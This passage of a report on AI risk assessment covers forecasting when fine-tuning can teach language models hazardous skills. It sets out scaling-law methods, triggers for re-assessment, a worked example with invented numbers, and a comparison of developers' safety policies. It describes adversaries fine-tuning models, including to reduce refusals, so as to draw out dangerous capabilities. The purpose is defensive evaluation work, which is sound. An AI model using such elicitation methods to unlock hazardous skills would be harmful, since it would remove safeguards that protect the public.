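Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including versions saved at different stages of pretraining. The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to succeed on all four before the end of pretraining, while the 3-billion-parameter models stayed at or near chance. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned six to nine versions of the 3-billion-parameter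 model, with datasets that often went down to a few hundred examples. They set aside the larger models' results to check the predictions.

The researchers measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, both before and after fine-tuning, so within one series, pretraining loss is a better measure of scale than parameter count. Losses are not directly comparable between series trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. To compare two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text, the researchers measured the loss of both on the same web pages. They then used the small models to predict, correctly, which version would improve first on MMLU.

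For a model with pretraining loss L, the formula is

score = baseline + slope × max(E − L, 0)

E is the loss at which the skill emerges. Above it, the score stays at the baseline, and below it, the score rises in a straight line. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fitted k, α and C together with the baseline and slope. They made the prediction by setting D to the number of examples in the prompt.

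On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, the margin the researchers had set for success. The errors ranged from 0.003 on CommonsenseQA to 0.064 on CoLA. To see how early the method would have worked, the researchers left out the most advanced versions of the small model and predicted again.

| Task | Furthest successful prediction, in training computation | Equivalent time at fivefold growth a year |
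|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead | 11 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times ahead | 10 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times ahead | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times ahead | 5 months |

Beyond these distances, the method could fail badly. On MMLU, leaving out two versions gave an error of 0.08, but leaving out three gave 0.66. Predictions for GSM8K failed at one intermediate distance but succeeded at a greater one, probably because of noise. The smallest datasets were often the most informative. Without the three smallest, the error exceeded 0.9 on CommonsenseQA and 1.5 on CoLA, though predictions for the other two tasks remained accurate.

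Snell and colleagues wanted to know when a skill appears without fine-tuning, but the same law yields a curve for required data. Solving it for D gives the number of examples at which a model with loss L begins to improve:

D = exp(((L − C) ÷ k)^(1/α))

With invented values of k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.8, a model with a loss of 2.22 needs about 10,000 examples, one with a loss of 2.04 needs 1,000, and one with a loss of 1.91 needs 100. Each tenfold reduction in examples takes a smaller fall in loss than the one before. But equal falls in loss take ever larger increases in computation, so the curve does not imply a constant exponent. The curve also estimates only the data needed for the first sign of a skill, and a dangerous level could take much more.

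The researchers applied the method to a harder case, the APPS programming problems, on which Meta's Llama 2 models almost always failed. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning the three available sizes on different amounts of data, they predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A different way of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider range, 225 to 830 billion. Nobody could check the prediction because Meta had released no larger Llama 2.

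Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the point of emergence. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that more pretraining would have caused, or draw out an ability the model already has. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and for models trained in very different ways, such as by imitating a larger model.

### Predictions from further ahead

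Later work has forecast considerably further ahead. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made test problems easier by degrees instead of fine-tuning the models. They put part of a worked solution in the prompt, showed the solution with some words hidden, or combined the model's next-token predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. With enough help, models that almost always failed the original problems scored well above zero.

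Apart from limits at the top and bottom, their formula makes accuracy an S-shaped function of

β₁ × log(scale) + β₂ × hint level + β₃

A stronger hint therefore has the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fitted the formula to small models at many hint levels, then set the hint level to zero to predict how a large model would perform without hints. They describe Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning data as another variable that can serve the same purpose as the hint.

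Using models trained on at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained on 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true figure, 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models trained on up to 10²² operations reduced that error to 12 points. At the current rate, training computation would take more than four years to grow a thousandfold, compared with eleven months for the increase covered by Snell and colleagues' best result.

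That success came under favourable conditions. The models came from a series built for studying scale, and the researchers trained extra copies of the smaller ones to average out chance differences. With only one copy at each size, the average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The other four series they studied were commercial releases that did not follow one fixed recipe. The method using a stronger model forecast these poorly, but the simpler hints still worked fairly well. Across all five series, averaging the forecasts from the two simpler hints beat the standard law in 17 of 19 comparisons.

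*Before They Can Solve* (2026), a narrower follow-up from NVIDIA and two American universities, estimates which pretrained models will become the best programming agents after further training. Its rankings of ten models closely matched their later results on a test of real software repairs. The method needs successful attempts by trained agents, so it cannot reveal a skill that no model yet has.

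*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in 30 small language models with identical designs, the appearance of one internal mechanism predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns. The mechanism typically appeared with about 15% of training still to go before the model learned the skill. This method works only when researchers know which mechanism precedes a skill, and they do not know this for hazardous skills.

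van Adrichem and colleagues predict how well a model will do without fine-tuning. When that score reaches a dangerous level, required data is already zero, and an adversary with 1,000 examples may have been able to reach it with an earlier model. Forecasting the earlier date would mean adding the amount of fine-tuning data to the formula. The researchers have not tried hints on safety tests, and the method depends on verified worked solutions. For a hazardous skill, a developer would have to commission these from experts and keep them secret, because they are also the examples an adversary needs.

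## Re-assessing models when required data falls

An assessor who expects required data to fall has to decide how long a negative finding stays valid. The answer for the tested model, whose size is fixed, differs from the answer for later models, which may be larger.

### New models and released models

A negative finding for one model does not carry over to a larger successor, so the successor needs its own test. If 1,000 examples were too few for the first model, a model ten times the size might need as few as 8 at a substitution exponent of 2.1, or as few as 800 at an exponent of 0.1.

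After a developer releases a model, its required data can fall only if someone finds a better training method or better training data. Such improvements can be large. Training on 817 examples chosen by Ye and colleagues improved a model's mathematics more than training on a public dataset about 140 times the size, though the examples probably drew out an existing skill instead of teaching missing facts. The gain came in one step, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a trend in model size.

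Newer models can also make an old model easier to fine-tune. They may write or correct training examples for it, which increases the amount of data an adversary can obtain even if the amount required stays the same.

When the required data falls, the developer of a hosted model can add safeguards, close the fine-tuning service or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded or stolen, so the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later falls in required data before publishing the weights. Testing the model again after release may still help to warn governments and inform the next release.

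### An assessment with an expiry date

A model's failure after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples doesn't show how close it came to succeeding. An assessor can learn much more by fine-tuning separate copies of the model on datasets of several sizes, from what a weak adversary could obtain to well above what a strong one could. Testing only one small dataset is especially risky for skills that a model learns only after many examples, as with some of Je and Raffel's tasks. Their method, which uses a few labelled examples to predict how much data a task needs, could help the assessor choose the dataset sizes.

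When more data makes the score worse, Je and Raffel carry forward the best score from any smaller data budget, because a practitioner would train on less data. An adversary would do the same, so an assessor should also carry forward the best score.

The assessor repeats the fine-tuning runs with different selections of examples and reports the required data as a range. If no tested number of examples is enough to reach the target, the assessor reports that the model needs more than the largest number tested, which is a weaker claim than saying the model cannot learn the skill. Testing several sizes from one model series gives an estimate of how required data changes with model size.

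The margin is the lower end of the range divided by the amount of data the adversary can obtain. For a hosted model, the margin has to last until the developer has completed the next test and acted on the result. For open weights, it has to last as long as the model remains useful to an adversary.

Some events should prompt a new test whatever the calendar says:

- the developer trains a larger model, or changes the pretraining text, for instance by dropping a filter;
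- the developer publishes the weights or opens a fine-tuning service;
- researchers publish a training method that cuts the data needed on comparable tasks by a large part of the remaining margin;
- an expert dataset or an automatic grader for the skill becomes public;
- a new model proves able to write good training examples for the skill.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know how much data it would take to teach its 32-billion-parameter model to troubleshoot a hazardous laboratory procedure. Experts set the dangerous level at 60% on a test kept out of the training data. The assessor assumes that the adversary can obtain 250 good answers, which would take one expert two and a half weeks at the earlier rate of 20 a day.

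The experts write 16,000 training answers. The assessor fine-tunes models of three sizes from the same series on four different amounts of data, three times each, for a total of 36 runs.

| Fine-tuning examples | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| 250 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 45% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| 16,000 | 66% | 69% | 72% |

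The largest model passes 60% at about 2,000 examples, halfway between 1,000 and 4,000 on a logarithmic scale. The middle model needs 4,000 and the smallest needs 8,000. Each fourfold increase in model size halves the number of examples needed, so the substitution exponent is 0.5.

The repeated runs give a range of 1,250 to 3,200 for the largest model and 5,000 to 12,800 for the smallest. Pairing opposite ends of these ranges puts the exponent anywhere from 0.16 to 0.84. A cautious assessor uses 1,250 for required data and 0.84 for the exponent. The margin is

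1,250 ÷ 250 = 5

Suppose first that the developer hosts the model and keeps the weights secure. If better training methods cut required data 1.6-fold a year and affordable data grows 1.25-fold, the margin halves every year, because 1.6 × 1.25 = 2. It then lasts

log 5 ÷ log 2 = 2.3 years

Both rates are guesses, so the assessor also tries a threefold annual decline, under which the margin lasts about 17.6 months. A new test and any new safeguards will take six months, so if the first assessment ended on 1 January 2027, the next has to begin by mid-December 2027.

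Publishing the weights would require a much larger margin. To cover five years, the margin would have to be 32 (2 to the power 5) at the slower rate and 243 (3 to the power 5) at the faster one. The lower end of required data would then have to be between 8,000 and 61,000 examples, depending on the rate. It is only 1,250, so the developer cannot justify an open release by arguing that adversaries lack the data.

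Suppose the developer finishes a successor with 128 billion parameters six months later. At an exponent of 0.84, the fourfold growth cuts the lower end of required data from 1,250 to about 390, and six months of improvement in methods at the slower rate cuts it to about 310. By then the adversary can obtain about 280. The new model therefore has almost no margin left, whereas the old model's margin would have lasted more than two years. At the faster rate of improvement, the new model would have no margin at all.

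The weakest input is the rate at which training methods improve. An advance like the one in Ye and colleagues' experiments would reduce the required data by far more than a fivefold margin allows for. For a hosted model, the list of triggering events can catch such a jump. Nothing can catch it for open weights, so a shortage of training data is a fragile reason for releasing them.

### What current policies require

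AI developers set out most of their rules for such tests in voluntary policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. The table compares three leading developers' commitments and includes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy for contrast. None of the testing provisions specifies a number of fine-tuning examples.

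| Policy | Fine-tuning in tests | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | At least basic fine-tuning, for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated gains from fine-tuning and other techniques |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No requirement | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
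| OpenAI, April 2025 | Given as an example of what to do if the weights will be released | A new frontier model, a major change such as releasing weights or enabling fine-tuning, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not named in the provisions on evaluation, which mention scaffolding, inference compute and "other augmentations" | A new frontier model, or a later version whose gains could undermine the case for accepting its risks |

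Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until February 2026, came closest to an assessment with an expiry date. It required informal forecasts of how further training and better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests. It also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model, or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, in the months after testing. Anthropic measured the accumulated gains in calendar time because it had no better metric, and it called the future effects very difficult to estimate.

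The other trigger, effective compute, counts improved algorithms as well as raw computation. A fourfold rise in it could still come with a large fall in required data. If the rise came entirely from computation, split evenly between model size and training text, the model would double in size. With an exponent of 2.1, that doubling alone would cut required data 4.3-fold, which is most of the margin in the worked example.

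Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced these rules with regular risk reports. Each report covers every model that Anthropic has publicly deployed, so the company reassesses older models even when they haven't changed. This suits released models because the data needed to fine-tune them falls slowly. But the policy leaves the choice of tests to Anthropic, and a report could repeat an old result without any new fine-tuning. Anthropic does the separate analyses only when a new model is significantly more capable, so a better way of training an old model would not prompt one.

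OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest of the three on fine-tuning. Its tests aim to approximate everything that the expected adversary could get out of a model, and the method depends on that adversary's access. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, watches for better techniques, and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". The framework doesn't specify how large an improvement would require a new test. OpenAI also presumes that a model it fine-tunes, distils or compresses from one below its High threshold needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. That presumption is reasonable for a customer-service assistant but not for a model trained on material close to a hazardous skill.

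OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework. The changes it described cover monitoring, alignment and security during training, but not data budgets.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the idea of a margin most directly. The company sets "alert thresholds" to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if models improve faster than the safety buffer allows for. To set such a threshold for an open-weight model, it would need to know how quickly the amount of data required for fine-tuning is falling.

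When Google DeepMind updates a model, it first uses the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores to check for a material change in capability. Those scores might not reveal a fall in the data needed for fine-tuning, since Je and Raffel found that a model's score before fine-tuning is a poor guide to how quickly it learns. The company's framework does acknowledge that other actors may put far more effort into drawing out capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk, and says that evaluations should therefore be conservative.

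In the European Union, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code has developers consider scaling laws and forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and data availability when they assess risk. Measurements of the fine-tuning data required across a model series would fit in that assessment.

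OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary of the company's framework under the Code, states that OpenAI documents why it considers each model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. OpenAI could include an expiry condition there, such as "Required data for this skill falls below 1,000 examples", which outsiders could check if the weights were public.

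The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement and lists model recalls among the European Commission's powers. A recall could stop a company from distributing a model but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

### Objections

A multi-budget assessment mainly requires expert time. In the worked example, 16,000 answers would take 16 experts ten weeks. The runs need little computation by comparison. With answers of 500 tokens and ten passes in each run, all 36 runs together would use about 1/24,000 of the computation needed to pretrain the largest model on 10 trillion tokens.

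Anthropic found that requiring tests every three months pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. Its first policy, from 2023, set that schedule, specified 1% of compute for drawing out capabilities, and required a sixfold buffer below each danger threshold. The company dropped all three requirements in October 2024, having also found that specific methods could become outdated. Anthropic (2026) still includes the company's review of that first year, which acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, that nobody could predict the buffer with confidence, and that quantitative predictions may become necessary.

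This experience is a good argument against re-testing at a fixed short interval, but not against re-testing after particular events. Developers could also vary the depth of the test. OpenAI already separates automated evaluations, which every covered model undergoes, from slower "deep dives". Developers could include a single fine-tuning run at the adversary's budget in the automated evaluations, and test the full set of budgets only on models whose score at that budget has risen.

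False alarms are a more serious problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed with multiple-choice questions that fine-tuning can teach a model the format of a test. The score then rises without any gain in the hazardous skill. As a control, the assessor can fine-tune another copy of the model on harmless questions in the same format and count only the difference between the two copies' scores. The assessor can also have different experts write the test and the training answers, and test practical judgement in a format that the training data never used.

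Neither remedy is perfect, so a high score after fine-tuning should lead to a harder test before anyone concludes that the model is dangerous. OpenAI takes this view of its automated evaluations. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not necessarily mean that it has. The company has nevertheless treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. That policy makes sense when the extra safeguards are easy to add and remove, but it does more harm when it means withholding weights that researchers and small companies would have used.

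The dataset is also dangerous. The 16,000 answers in the example are eight times what the largest model needs, so anyone who stole them along with the weights could teach the model the skill immediately. The fine-tuned copies that passed the test would be even more dangerous. An assessor can delete those copies and store the answers separately from the weights, but the risk of theft remains.

A smaller hazardous dataset would often be enough. If the experts had written only 1,000 answers, the 32-billion-parameter model would have reached 54%, and the assessor could have reported that the model needs more than 1,000 examples, for a margin of at least 4 instead of 5. Under the threefold annual decline, the next test would have to start about nine months after the first instead of nearly twelve, but the experts would have written one-sixteenth as much dangerous material.

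The assessor cannot measure the trend with the small dataset, because all three models would fall short of 60% and the assessor would know only that each needs more than 1,000 examples. The assessor could estimate the trend using a harmless subject with similar demands, such as troubleshooting ordinary laboratory work. But exponents differ so much between tasks that the assessor would have to put a wide range around the substitute's exponent, and would still need to test a successor model separately.

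Re-assessment is largely unnecessary for a single model if an assessor has fine-tuned it on far more data than any adversary could gather and it still failed to learn the hazardous skill. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss followed much the same logic. A model that failed with 16,000 examples, for instance, would need more than 64 times the data available to an adversary with 250. If the required data halved every year, that margin would last six years.

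The test's margin would protect a successor much less reliably, because with an exponent of 2.1, a tenfold increase in model size would use up the whole margin in one release. The margin is also generous only for the training methods the assessor used.

Testing only with a large data budget is even less informative when the model succeeds. All three models in the example pass 60% with 16,000 examples, so this test would class them all as dangerous. It would not show that the largest needs only a quarter as much data as the smallest, or how far any of them is from the 250 examples the adversary can obtain. A developer with only that result would have to restrict all three models or ignore the finding.
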